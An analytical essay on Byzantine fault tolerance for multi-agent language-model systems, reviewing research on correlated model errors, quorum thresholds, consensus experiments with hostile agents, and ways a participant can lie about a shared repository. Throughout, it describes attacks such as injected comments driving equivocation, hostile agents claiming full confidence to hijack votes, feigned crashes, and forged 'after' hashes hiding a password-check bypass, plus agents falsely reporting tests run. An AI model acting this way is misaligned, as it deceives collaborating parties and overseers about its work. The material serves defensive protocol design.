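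The other participants cannot distinguish this from an honest mistake, but an attacker has chosen the mistake and its timing, and can put the same comment in front of every agent that opens the file. If the harness controls formatting, signing and the record of past statements, the attacker can pick Firm B's answer but cannot make Firm B give two conflicting ones. If the model can use the signing key or send messages through a general-purpose tool, the attacker can make it equivocate, selectively withhold messages, or collude with others. Firm B's agent is then a Byzantine participant, even though Firm B is honest and its signatures still verify.

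In the last case, the owner wants to cheat. Firm B can rewrite its own harness, which removes every protection in the table, but it may not need to. It can instead instruct the model to claim far more files than it needs, mark every task as urgent, and dispute every conflict report. Each message obeys MPAC's rules, and the model has made no mistake, since it is doing what its principal asked.

### Wrong answers are not crashes

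One remedy for an agent's mistakes is to ask several agents and take the most common answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system for business tasks such as reconciling invoices. A planner splits the task into small steps, and inexpensive models attempt each step five times by default. A program then groups the answers by meaning. If the largest group holds at least 60% of the answers, a language model picks the best answer in it. Otherwise the system collects more answers, up to 13.

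Patel and colleagues reason that models make mistakes but do not actively try to defeat the vote. They therefore treat model errors as crash faults and conclude that 2f + 1 agents are enough to tolerate f faulty ones, whereas Byzantine faults would require 3f + 1.

A language model's wrong answers should not be classified as crashes. A process that can only crash never returns a wrong value, so any answer it gives is correct. If model errors were crashes, the system could accept the first answer it received without counting votes, and f + 1 agents would be enough to guarantee an answer even if f of them crashed. Crash-tolerant protocols use 2f + 1 replicas to make quorums overlap, not to outvote wrong answers.

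Having 2f + 1 agents can still be enough if a trusted program collects their answers and at most f of those answers are wrong or missing. At least f + 1 correct answers then arrive, and they outnumber the wrong ones. With five agents, for example, three correct answers outnumber two wrong ones, even if the two wrong agents are malicious and working together.

This argument requires an honest vote counter, correct answers that the counter can recognise as matching, and no more than f failures. Patel and colleagues' system has one operator, who can run the counter. When the protocol runs between Firm A and Firm B, whoever runs the counter could misreport the result, which brings back the problem of the dishonest coordinator.

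The limit of f failures is harder to justify. If each agent is wrong 5% of the time and the errors are independent, the probability that at least three of five are wrong is

10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 1,200 errors per million steps. With 13 agents, a wrong majority needs seven errors, and the same calculation gives about one per million. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million for their full system, which is the manufacturing standard that gives it its name.

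They defend independence partly on the ground that each run uses a different random seed. A new seed changes the sampling, but it does not change what the model learned in training. Patel and colleagues do consider correlated errors, and give this upper limit on the system's error rate:

(1 − ρ)P + ρp.

Here P is the error rate if agents' errors are independent, p is one agent's error rate, and ρ is the correlation between agents' errors. They estimate ρ at about 0.08 for models from different families. With p = 0.05, the second term alone is 0.004, or 4,000 errors per million, which is more than a thousand times the reported rate. The true rate could be well below this limit, but the formula does not support the reported 3.4 per million.

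The paper nevertheless says that 11 agents could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, which looks like an algebra mistake. By its own formula, 11 agents miss the target even with zero correlation, and 13 agents can tolerate a correlation of only about 0.00005.

Patel and colleagues also assume that agents seldom make the same mistake. If a step has |Y| possible outputs, they put the probability that all the wrong answers match at no more than 1/(|Y| − 1). This bound may help when the output is an invoice total, which has many possible values. But when agents vote to approve or reject an edit, there are only two possible outputs and the bound is 1, which is no limit, since every agent that is wrong about a harmful edit approves it. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the agents share, and in their tests it failed on ambiguous tasks and on tasks that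 needed knowledge none of the agents had.

### Thresholds for honest mistakes

*The Honest Quorum Problem*, a July 2026 preprint by He and Yu, is about shared mistakes. In its model, N agents vote on a proposed change, and at most f of them are Byzantine. The others follow every rule. They examine the same change and the same evidence, and each signs one vote to endorse, reject or abstain. When q agents endorse the change, their signatures form a certificate and the change goes ahead.

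Whether the change is acceptable is a separate fact. He and Yu define V(x, s) as 1 if change x is valid in state s, and 0 otherwise. An *epistemic fault*, their name for a semantic fault, is a wrong vote by an agent that follows the rules. These faults are *coherent* when they converge on the same wrong result and *dispersive* when they scatter. Dispersive faults can delay valid changes, but an invalid change can pass only with coherent faults or enough Byzantine votes.

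The model sets two limits on these errors, and neither counts the f Byzantine agents:

- e is the largest number of rule-following agents that endorse the same bad change, except with some small probability δ.
- u is the largest number of rule-following agents whose votes are no help to a good change, because they reject it, abstain, time out or answer in an unusable form. This too may fail with a small probability, ε.

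He and Yu prove that agreement does not imply validity. Even if no agent is Byzantine, q agents can endorse a bad change by mistake, each signing one vote on time. Their votes form a proper certificate, so any consensus protocol that accepts proper certificates can decide on the change, and every replica will record the same decision. Agreement and termination both hold even though the change is bad, because the definition of agreement does not refer to V.

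The same result holds for any rule that depends only on identities, signatures and votes. If two situations produce exactly the same messages, but the change is harmless in one and harmful in the other, a rule that accepts the harmless change also accepts the harmful one. A guarantee of validity therefore needs something besides the votes, such as a check that a program can run, a trusted verifier, independent evidence, or a justified limit on e.

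Copies of one model do not provide such a limit. Suppose a model always misses a certain kind of security hole, and one bad edit in 200 contains one. If q agents run copies of this model, the panel approves at least one bad edit in 200. Going from 7 copies to 70 does not change this minimum, as long as the copies can still reach the threshold by themselves. He and Yu call this minimum the common-mode replication floor.

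For a panel with a justified e and u, they derive three conditions on the threshold q.

A bad change can receive f votes from Byzantine agents and e votes from mistaken ones, so the threshold q must be greater than f + e.

The usual overlap condition, **2q > N + f**, prevents certificates for two conflicting changes. It does not include e because a mistaken agent still signs only one vote.

A good change must be able to pass even if all f Byzantine agents refuse to vote and u other votes are unusable, so q ≤ N − f − u.

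Suppose ten organisations each contribute one agent to a panel that reviews edits for Firm A and Firm B. One agent is Byzantine and up to two votes are unusable, so N = 10, f = 1 and u = 2. If e = 3, the first condition requires q > 4, the second requires 2q > 11, and the third requires q ≤ 7, so the panel can use a threshold q of 6 or 7.

If e = 6, the first condition requires at least 8 endorsements but the third allows at most 7, so no threshold satisfies both. With a threshold of 7 or lower, six mistaken agents and one liar can approve a bad edit, and with 8 or higher, three missing votes can block a good one.

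Adding an eleventh agent would solve this if e stayed at 6, because a threshold of 8 would then satisfy all three conditions. But if the new agent makes the same mistakes as the others, e rises to 7, and the panel needs 9 endorsements when it can count on only 8.

### How many agents will be wrong together

All of this depends on knowing e. He and Yu propose to estimate it by giving the whole panel changes whose validity is already known, for example from an executable policy check. For each invalid change, the tester counts the rule-following agents that endorse it. The estimate of e is a high percentile of these counts, plus an allowance for sampling error. He and Yu have not run such a study, and the figures in their worked example are invented.

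Small values of δ require very large samples. If none of about 60 sampled bad changes draws more than e endorsements, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of similar changes would exceed e. Lowering that bound to one in a million would require a sample of about three million.

Even a good estimate of δ applies only to a randomly chosen bad change. If δ is 5%, one bad change in twenty may still exceed e. An attacker who knows which models are on the panel can look for those changes and submit them. He and Yu say that a panel exposed to such an attacker needs a limit that holds for every change the attacker could choose, or a larger f that counts the manipulated agents as Byzantine. They also recommend that estimates expire, typically after 30 days, or immediately if any agent's model changes.

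Measuring how often pairs of agents fail together is easier, but it does not determine e. If three agents are each wrong half the time and their errors are independent, all three are wrong together one time in eight. If instead the number of wrong agents is always odd, with each such combination equally likely, any two agents still look independent, but all three are wrong together one time in four.

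Pairwise studies can still show whether independence is plausible. One common measure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for multiple-choice questions. Counting only the questions both models get wrong keeps two strong models from seeming correlated just because they are both usually right. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) refines the idea by sampling every model five times on each question and comparing all 25 pairs of answers, so one unlucky sample matters less.

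In an experiment that Knight and Leveson published in 1986, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a version of the same missile-defence program without communicating. The versions then ran on a million random inputs, and they failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes this experiment and reports a repeat of it with AI agents.

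Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an initial screening. Two or more of these programs failed on 429 of one million inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

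Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 131. More than two-thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures. Correlated errors therefore make redundancy less effective than the independence formula predicts, but do not eliminate its benefit.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems to measure how much shared failures reduce the benefit of majority voting. If one program fails 10 of 100 tests and another fails 20, they would be expected to share two failures if they failed independently, and the study compares the observed number with that. Majority votes among three or five programs gave only 43% or 44% of the improvement expected from independent failures. When all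 the programs came from the same model, the figure was below 30%. With five programs, average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91.

The results are worse in a test of legal knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that get a question wrong choose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which model was right.

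*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that errors were more correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture, and also between more accurate models. Replacing a panel's weak models with strong ones may therefore reduce the number of mistakes but increase the proportion that the models share.

Models also make correlated errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Even excellent forecasters would show some correlation, because everyone who gave a surprising event low odds errs in the same direction. The 0.77 figure is not comparable to Patel and colleagues' 0.08 and cannot be used in their formula, because the studies measure different things.

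These results make independence a poor default assumption and suggest that mixing models helps only partly. None of them gives a value of e for a panel that reviews edits.

### Between crash and Byzantine

Some fault models divide up the space between crashing and arbitrary behaviour. Basilic, a family of consensus protocols that Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli published in 2022, uses three classes. *Deceitful* processes threaten safety, for instance by sending conflicting messages. *Benign* processes threaten only progress, for instance by stopping. *Byzantine* processes can do both. According to He and Yu, the model allows consensus only if

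n > 3t + d + 2b,

where t, d and b are the numbers of Byzantine, deceitful and benign processes. Ten processes can therefore tolerate one Byzantine, two deceitful and two benign ones, since 3 + 2 + 4 = 9. If the designer treated all five as Byzantine, the group would need 16.

A semantic fault does not fit any of these classes well. The mistaken agent sends everyone the same vote, so it does not threaten agreement as a deceitful process does. But it can help a harmful edit pass, which a benign process cannot. He and Yu's e covers this case, and their u covers mistakes that only cause delay.

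An owner who wants to cheat requires a different kind of model. *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* (Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues, 2005) considers services whose machines belong to different organisations, and divides participants into Byzantine, altruistic and rational ones. Altruistic participants follow the protocol even when they would gain by breaking it, while rational ones deviate when it benefits them. The protocol must tolerate a limited number of Byzantine participants and make compliance the best choice for the rational ones.

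This describes Firm B better than the Byzantine model does. Firm B probably doesn't want to wreck the repository, but it may claim 40 files for a task that needs three if that keeps Firm A out of its way. The session could discourage this by releasing unused files after ten minutes or by limiting how many each firm can hold. These rules change the principal's incentives, but they would not stop Firm B's model from misreading a function, because Firm B did not choose that mistake and gains nothing from it.

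A model can also act against its principal's incentives. If Firm B's model concedes disputes too readily, it may look altruistic to Firm A, even though Firm B would have fought for its edit. A designer who assumes that every agent pursues its principal's interests would get this case wrong.

A simpler approach is to call every faulty agent Byzantine. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, for a system where agents exchange and revise answers. Their definition includes "faulty Byzantine" agents, which follow the protocol but give wrong answers, and "adversarial Byzantine" agents, which may do anything. They point out that the other agents cannot tell the two apart, which is a good reason for a recipient to treat a suspicious message with the same caution whatever caused it. This approach also avoids relying on another firm's harness, and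 it covers an injected agent that starts to equivocate.

Treating language-model agents as Byzantine is safe only if the designer counts enough of them as Byzantine. With f = 1 and e = 3, He and Yu's conservative version of the rule requires 3(f + e) + 1 = 13 agents, while their separate conditions can be met with 8 agents if u = 2. The five extra agents may be worth adding to avoid having to trust anyone's harness. But if all 13 agents run the same model and it misjudges an edit, there may be 13 wrong votes, and the calculation allows for only four.

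Using a single label also makes it harder to see which remedy would work. Larger quorum overlaps stop equivocation, but they don't correct a misreading that the agents share. For that, the panel needs an executable test or evidence from a different source. More time may help if a model is slow, but not if its owner is dishonest. Lee and colleagues keep some of the distinction by describing faulty agents as only temporarily Byzantine, since such an agent may correct its answer after seeing better ones.

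The firms' response would also depend on the cause. If Firm B's agent approved a harmful edit because its model analyzed the code incorrectly, Firm A might ask for better tests before the next commit. If Firm B had altered its harness to send conflicting votes, Firm A would more likely end the session and consult its lawyers.

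## Experiments on agreement among language-model agents with hostile members

Since 2025, several research teams have run experiments that add hostile agents to groups of language-model agents. Some measured whether the honest agents reach agreement, and others measured whether the group answers questions correctly. A group can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Agreeing on a number

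Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether agents can agree when none has a reason to prefer one outcome over another. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and the group has to settle on one of these numbers. In each round, every agent sends all the others a number and a short justification, then votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. A run counts as valid consensus if it ends by vote with all honest agents holding the same number, and at least one of them started with that number.

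Without hostile members, ordinary programs can agree on a number in one round by all taking the smallest one they see. Language-model agents reached valid consensus in only 41.6% of 600 runs with no hostile agent. The runs used two small open models, Qwen3-14B, which succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and Qwen3-8B, which succeeded in 15.8%. The success rate was 46.6% for groups of four agents and 33.3% for groups of sixteen.

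Warning agents about hostile participants also made agreement less likely. Qwen3-14B reached valid consensus in 75.4% of runs when the prompt did not mention hostile agents, but in 59.1% when it said they might be present, and it took about twice as long. This is a concern for systems like MPAC, where agents have good reason to be wary because they work with other firms' agents.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four hostile agents to eight honest ones, all using Qwen3-14B. The hostile agents could send any number, give false reasons, and adapt to what the others had done. The simulator stopped them from forging identities or suppressing messages. It also made them send the same message to everyone, so they could not equivocate, which is the behaviour that larger quorum overlaps guard against. Berdoz and colleagues nevertheless report that a single hostile agent made the success rate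 collapse. Most failures were timeouts, and the honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number.

The design of the game partly explains the timeouts. The hostile agents are told that they win if the deadline passes and that voting to continue is usually best. The stopping rule also counts hostile agents in the total. With three hostile agents among 11, stopping takes eight votes, so if the hostile agents refuse, all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round. The experiment therefore shows that these agents are easy to stall, but it is weaker evidence about an attacker who wants a particular number to win. The largest test, with four hostile agents out of 12, is also just outside the n > 3f bound.

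Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used 15 honest agents and a growing number of hostile ones, each instructed to pull the group towards high or low numbers. The game ran for a fixed number of rounds without a stopping vote, and succeeded if all honest agents ended with the same number. The agents often failed even when n > 3f. In one set of experiments, they succeeded in one of ten runs with two hostile agents and three of ten with four. Playing more rounds did not reliably help.

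Anand and Pappas then added a filter, written in ordinary code, that discards the f highest and f lowest numbers from each round before the model receives them. Suppose five honest agents send 20, 22, 23, 25 and 26, while two hostile agents send 1 and 49. With f = 2, the filter discards 1, 20, 26 and 49, and the model receives only 22, 23 and 25. If there are at most f hostile agents, every remaining number lies within the range of the honest agents' numbers.

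With this filter, the agents succeeded in nearly every run. It also worked when the designers overestimated the number of hostile agents. With f set to 6, all ten runs succeeded in each setting with zero, two or four hostile agents. Without the filter, the success rates were 60%, 30% and 20%, respectively. The filter helped even when there were no hostile agents, which suggests that the failures were partly due to how the model handled widely spread numbers.

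The classical proof for this kind of filter assumes that each agent then applies a fixed formula to the remaining numbers. Here a language model chooses the next number, so the proof does not apply and the near-perfect success rate is only an empirical result. The attackers were also easy to filter, because they pushed towards the extremes and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker who stayed inside the honest range could evade it. They also found that the filter kept working when n was below 3f + 1. This is consistent with the theory, which implies only that some attack must succeed there.

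*Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) considers a more capable attacker in a game where agents must gather at one position on a line. It includes an attacker that follows a prompt and one trained by reinforcement learning with a model of how the honest agents behave.

### Six malicious agents out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of language-model agents can tolerate six malicious members out of seven. The n > 3f bound would allow only two.

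Zheng and colleagues used ten school maths problems and ten questions that test whether a model can tell harmless requests from dangerous ones. In their first experiment, the one honest agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and the six malicious agents on GPT-3.5-turbo. The six were "malicious" only in the sense that their model was weaker and the questions had been picked because weaker models tend to do badly on them. They had no instructions to deceive anyone. The agents answered, read each other's answers and revised their own. When every agent could communicate with every other, the group got nine of ten maths problems and eight of ten safety questions right.

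The supposedly malicious agents were often right as well. In a later test with the same two models, the seven agents' average accuracy on the maths problems was 70% before they exchanged any messages. Even if the honest agent was always right, the other six must have averaged at least

(0.70 × 7 − 1) / 6 = 0.65,

or 65% correct answers.

The result would not refute the bound even if the six agents had lied. Under the bound, when n ≤ 3f, every protocol has some pattern of faulty behaviour that defeats it, so surviving one pattern proves little. The task also differs from Firm B's. Honest agents can ignore every message and solve a maths problem themselves, and those who solve it correctly will agree without a protocol, whereas Firm B's agent cannot work out by itself which edit the group has accepted as number 41. Finally, if six of seven agents are hostile, the one honest agent has no other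 honest agent to disagree with.

Zheng and colleagues also propose a voting method called CP-WBFT that gives more weight to confident agents. Each agent produces an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. It then adopts a neighbour's answer if that neighbour is more confident. Finally, the program groups identical answers and gives each answer r the average confidence of the agents that support it:

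score(r) = (1/|A_r|) × Σ C_i, summed over the agents i in A_r.

Here A_r is the set of agents that support r, and C_i is agent i's confidence. The highest score wins, and the number of supporters matters only in a tie.

In one version, each model states its confidence in its own answer. With six GPT-3.5-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, all connected to each other, this version got nine of ten maths problems right but only three of ten safety questions. The other uses a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether its answer is correct. With Llama 3.1 as the honest agent and the older Llama 3 as the other six, only one in seven initial answers was correct, but the group got every question right in every network layout.

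The second version shows that a model's activations can help identify a lone correct answer, at least on ten selected questions. But it requires access to every model's activations. Firm A could not read those of Firm B's model, so it would have to accept whatever confidence Firm B's harness reported.

A hostile agent can easily exploit this. Suppose six honest agents reject an edit with confidence 0.9, and one hostile agent approves it with confidence 1.0. In the first step, all six honest agents switch to the hostile agent's answer. The hostile agent would win even without that step, because the average confidence is 1.0 for approval and 0.9 for rejection, and the six-to-one headcount does not affect the result. Adding more honest agents would make no difference unless one of them also reported confidence 1.0.

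Lee and colleagues tested this attack on a group of four GPT-5 agents, two weaker GPT-4o agents and one hostile agent that always claimed a confidence of 1.0. On 30 commonsense questions, with all agents connected, the agents' average accuracy fell from 69.0% before they exchanged answers to 14.3% afterwards. The group's majority answer was right on 16.7% of questions. In another test, with smaller models on problems from the AIME 2025 maths competition, the majority was wrong on every problem.

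### Letting the recipient judge

Lee and colleagues' own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores the sender's confidence. Each agent goes through the following steps:

1. It answers the question, then asks its own model to rate that answer between 0 and 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours in the network.
3. It asks its own model to rate each answer it receives.
4. Among the neighbours' answers that it rated below its own, it discards up to F of the lowest.
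5. It gives its model the remaining answers with their ratings and asks for a revised answer. The model may keep the old one.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 5 for a set number of rounds, rating their revised answers each time. Lee and colleagues used six rounds. Each agent makes one model call for its first answer and two in each round, so seven agents need 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 calls per question.

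The method assumes that each agent has at most F unreliable neighbours, counting both weak and hostile ones. It also needs a network connected enough that, for any two groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. A fully connected network of seven agents meets this condition for F = 3.

Lee and colleagues derive two properties from these assumptions. First, discarding answers never splits the network into isolated parts, because at least one agent's answers can always reach all the other agents, directly or through intermediaries. Second, an agent keeps only answers that it rated at least as high as its lowest-rated answer from a reliable agent.

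They state the second property for all agents, but it holds only for reliable ones. Suppose a weak agent rates its own answer at 0.2, a hostile agent's at 0.3, and every reliable agent's at 0.9. It rates none of its neighbours' answers below its own, so it discards none of them, including the hostile one. The model still receives the higher-rated answers, so the agent may recover when it revises.

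Neither property guarantees that the ratings are accurate. If an agent's model rates a convincing wrong answer 0.95, the filter will probably keep it, however well connected the network is. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that an overconfident agent can give correct answers low ratings and discard them.

Lee and colleagues' method, Self-Anchored Consensus, got 83.3% of the commonsense questions right, compared with 16.7% for confidence weighting. They also tested both methods on problems from a 2025 Harvard–MIT maths competition, using four honest GPT-5.6 Sol agents and three hostile agents. Self-Anchored Consensus got 93.3% right and confidence weighting got 10.0%. But the honest agents had solved every problem before the discussion started, so they would have scored higher by keeping their initial answers.

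Discussion helped more when the honest agents had something to learn. In a fully connected network of small Qwen models working on 500 maths problems, the weaker honest agents improved from 42% to 55% and the stronger ones from 68% to 72%.

The hostile agents in these tests only replayed a weak model's answer to an unrelated question, which a capable model should find easy to reject. An attacker that wrote a plausible but subtly wrong solution would be a harder test of the ratings the method depends on.

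### Taking the median of several judges

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, present DecentLLMs, a leaderless system in which some agents write answers and others judge them. They avoided using a leader because a hostile one can delay the group, and because the group may accept a leader's mediocre answer when another agent has a better one.

The user sends a question to all the writing agents, which answer it independently. Each member of a group of evaluators then scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, including factual accuracy and logical consistency. The evaluators exchange their scores, and each computes the *geometric median* for every answer. This method treats each evaluator's five scores as a point in five-dimensional space and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. With only one criterion, it would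 give the ordinary median. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

The geometric median limits the influence of a dishonest evaluator. In Jo and Park's worked example, one hostile evaluator out of nine gave the best answer zero out of 100. The simple average of the nine totals would have been 78.9, but the geometric median was 88.2. Honest evaluators can also be badly wrong. In the same example, two of them gave full marks to an incorrect answer, which came fourth out of ten, ahead of two correct ones.

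DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 questions from a difficult multiple-choice benchmark correctly. Jo and Park compare this with 64 for a system that needs two-thirds of the votes to accept a leader's answer, and 50 for one that needs a simple majority. Instead of running either system in full, they assumed that each would accept the answer at a fixed position in the evaluators' ranking, such as the middle one for majority voting. The comparison therefore mostly shows that the top-ranked answer is better than one further down.

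Jo and Park also tested resistance to hostile evaluators, but on only one question. They started with eight honest evaluators and added up to seven hostile ones, which gave full marks to a hostile worker and zero to everyone else. The correct answer won with up to six hostile evaluators, but the hostile worker's answer won with seven, even though eight of the 15 evaluators were honest. Jo and Park say in one place that an honest majority is enough, but in another that this group can tolerate at most six hostile evaluators.

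With ordinary medians, an honest majority may not be enough. Suppose eight honest evaluators give scores that range from 50 to 100 for a good answer and from 20 to 60 for a bad one. Seven hostile evaluators give the good answer 0 and the bad one 100. The median of the 15 scores is the eighth in order, which is 50 for the good answer and 60 for the bad one. Both medians are within the honest range, but the bad answer wins. The median works better when honest evaluators agree closely, which depends on the models and the question. Jo and Park made such agreement relatively easy by having the hostile worker insert advertisements and change numbers at random.

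### Equivocation and stronger models

None of these experiments includes an agent that equivocates, meaning that it deliberately sends different answers to different recipients. Berdoz and colleagues rule this out, and the agents that Zheng and colleagues call malicious are weaker models. Lee and colleagues include equivocation in their definition of a hostile agent, but their attackers send everyone the same replayed answer. Jo and Park expect equivocation and use *reliable broadcast*, a protocol that prevents honest recipients from accepting different messages from one sender. They do not test it against an equivocating agent.

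Evidence about the strongest models of 2026 is also scarce. The number games used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3-14B did about four times as well as Qwen3-8B, so larger models may fail much less often. Lee and colleagues' GPT-5.6 Sol test uses a much stronger model, but it measures correct answers to maths problems. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes a six-agent system built from GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a recent Qwen model, in which one or two compromised agents try to spread false claims. No published experiment appears to test whether frontier models can reach agreement when some members equivocate.

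### Who should run the protocol

The systems also differ in how much of the protocol they leave to a language model.

| System | What the models do | What ordinary code does |
|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | Choose each new number and vote on when to stop | Delivers messages and counts the votes to stop |
| Anand and Pappas | Choose each new number | Discards the highest and lowest numbers first |
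| Zheng and colleagues | Answer and, in one version, state their confidence | Compares confidence and selects an answer |
| Lee and colleagues | Answer, rate other answers and revise | Discards the lowest-rated answers |
| Jo and Park | Write answers and score them | Broadcasts messages, computes medians and selects the winner |

The quorum argument is difficult to apply to Berdoz and colleagues' game because the models carry out the agreement themselves. The argument relies on honest members sticking to their first approval, but a language model may change its vote. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) reports that agents frequently revise their solutions after reading each other's reasoning, so two agents that agree in one round may disagree in the next. Revision can improve an answer, but a protocol needs a point after which a vote is final.

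Self-Anchored Consensus does not provide that point either. Each agent ends with its own answer, and the experimenters count those answers to get the majority figures. Firm A and Firm B would still need a protocol to decide which answer to record.

The alternative is to let models propose or judge while ordinary code runs the consensus. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to groups that assess claims. Each agent writes a verdict with its reasons and evidence, and the code distributes these proposals by reliable broadcast. A result needs a certificate signed by 2f + 1 different members of a group of at least 3f + 1. An agent that tries to equivocate cannot make honest members work from different sets of proposals.

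Xu and colleagues found that an attacker could still manipulate the result without breaking any of this code. In their example, five honest agents judge that the evidence for a claim is insufficient and three judge that it supports the claim. Two hostile agents also vote "support", tying the vote at five each. The protocol's published rule breaks ties in favour of "support", and five signatures are enough for a certificate when f = 2, so the honest minority's verdict becomes the official result. Xu and colleagues fixed this with four lines of code that require a verdict to lead by at least one vote.

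Agents that vote with the majority but give corrupted reasons were harder to handle. The detection method measured how far each proposal's meaning was from the others. But honest agents' explanations often differed from each other more than from the corrupted ones, and 90% of the attacks designed to evade detection succeeded. Requiring a stricter output format made the honest proposals about twenty times less varied, which made the corrupted ones stand out. This is a good reason for Firm A and Firm B to ask their agents for specific fields, such as the affected functions and the tests they ran, instead of a paragraph of explanation.

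Running consensus in ordinary code does not close the gap between agreement and validity that He and Yu describe. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives the example of an authorised command that deletes the only usable backup. A correct consensus protocol will copy that command to every replica. The paper proposes having a panel of models review such commands before they run, although the models' errors may be correlated.

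For the two firms, the second design is easier to defend because each harness can limit its model to one answer per proposal and abstain if the model hasn't answered by the deadline. If a model is indecisive, as Berdoz and colleagues' stalled agents were, the group then loses one vote, and a quorum can still approve the edit if enough other members have answered.

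## How a participant can lie about shared state

A quorum can agree on which edit to accept and still be wrong about what is in the repository, because much of its information comes from the participants. Suppose the coordinator is honest but Firm B's agent makes false claims. The coordinator receives the same message whether Firm B ordered the false claims or the agent's model made a mistake.

| False claim | Example | What could expose it |
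|---|---|---|
| A change that never happened | The agent commits a fix to the login file but leaves the file as it was | Reading the file |
| An undeclared change | It edits the payment code and sends no commit | Comparing the files with the last recorded hashes |
| A false state reference | It saves one version of a file and reports the hash of another | Recomputing the hash |
| Too narrow a scope | It announces one file and edits three | Comparing the edit with the announcement |
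| Work not done | It says it read every file or ran the tests | A log of its tool calls, or a rerun of the tests |
| A feigned crash | It goes silent so that Firm A's agent takes over its task | Nothing reliable |

MPAC looks for conflicts by comparing the files that agents declare, so a file that Firm B's agent leaves out never appears in a conflict report. Honest agents leave files out too. Qian and colleagues give the example of a refactoring that will eventually touch every caller of a function, which a list of files cannot express. An agent that discovers this midway can widen its intent, and the coordinator then compares the files again. None of the paper's adversarial test categories covers a commit to a file outside the declared scope. The coordinator could catch such a commit by comparing the committed files with the declared ones, but it would miss an edit that the agent never commits.

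An agent can exploit the recovery process by pretending to crash. When an agent's regular "still here" messages stop, the coordinator suspends its intents, and another agent can ask to take one over, subject to approval under the session's rules. Suppose Firm B's agent goes silent halfway through a risky change to the login code. Firm A's agent takes over, completes the change and commits it, so the result is recorded under Firm A's name. Firm B's agent can reconnect later and blame its network, and in an asynchronous system nobody can prove otherwise. Firm A can best protect itself by discarding the unfinished work and starting from the last committed version.

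### What the commit check can detect

Each MPAC commit carries a hash of the affected files before the edit and another after it. Suppose the coordinator's record for the login file is a1f3. (A real SHA-256 hash has 64 hexadecimal digits.)

1. Firm A's agent commits an edit with "before" a1f3 and "after" 7c20. The "before" hash matches the record, so the coordinator accepts the commit and records 7c20.
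2. Firm B's agent, which started from the old file, commits with "before" a1f3 and "after" e95b. The record is now 7c20, so the coordinator rejects the commit as stale.
3. Firm B's agent fetches the new file, redoes its work, and commits with "before" 7c20 and "after" b6d8. The coordinator accepts this and records b6d8.

The check works well for catching an honest agent that has fallen behind, but it is weaker against a dishonest one because a matching "before" hash shows only that the sender knew the current hash. Firm B's agent could have copied 7c20 from Firm A's commit without opening the file.

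The "after" hash is weaker still. Suppose the file that Firm B's agent saved in step 3 also contains a line that skips the password check, and its true hash is d40e. If the coordinator never reads the storage, it can't check the reported hash, b6d8, and would accept any string of the right length.

Firm A's agent then reads the file, computes d40e, and sends that as the "before" hash of its next commit. The coordinator has b6d8 on record, so it rejects the honest commit as stale, and fetching the file again does not help. If Firm A's agent instead copies b6d8 from the record without hashing the file, the coordinator accepts the commit and nobody notices the discrepancy.

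MPAC's check after a coordinator crash has the same gap, because an agent that edited files during the outage can report the expected hash.

The coordinator needs the file's contents to verify an "after" hash. In the Python package, the coordinator holds the files, so it could compute the hash itself. With separate storage, it would need read access or a storage service that reports every new hash. Even a verified hash only identifies the contents and does not show that the edit is the bug fix Firm B's agent described.

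### Declaring a change or asking first

In MPAC's post-commit model, the coordinator has no information about a change unless the agent reports it, and if a conflict appears afterwards, someone may have to undo finished work. The two firms use the pre-commit model, which gives Firm A a say before the login code changes.

But an agent that receives permission may still make a different change. Firm B's agent could propose removing duplicated code, receive approval, and then save a version that also skips the password check. MPAC treats the operation as committed once the agent itself reports making the edit. The agent could also edit a file without proposing anything.

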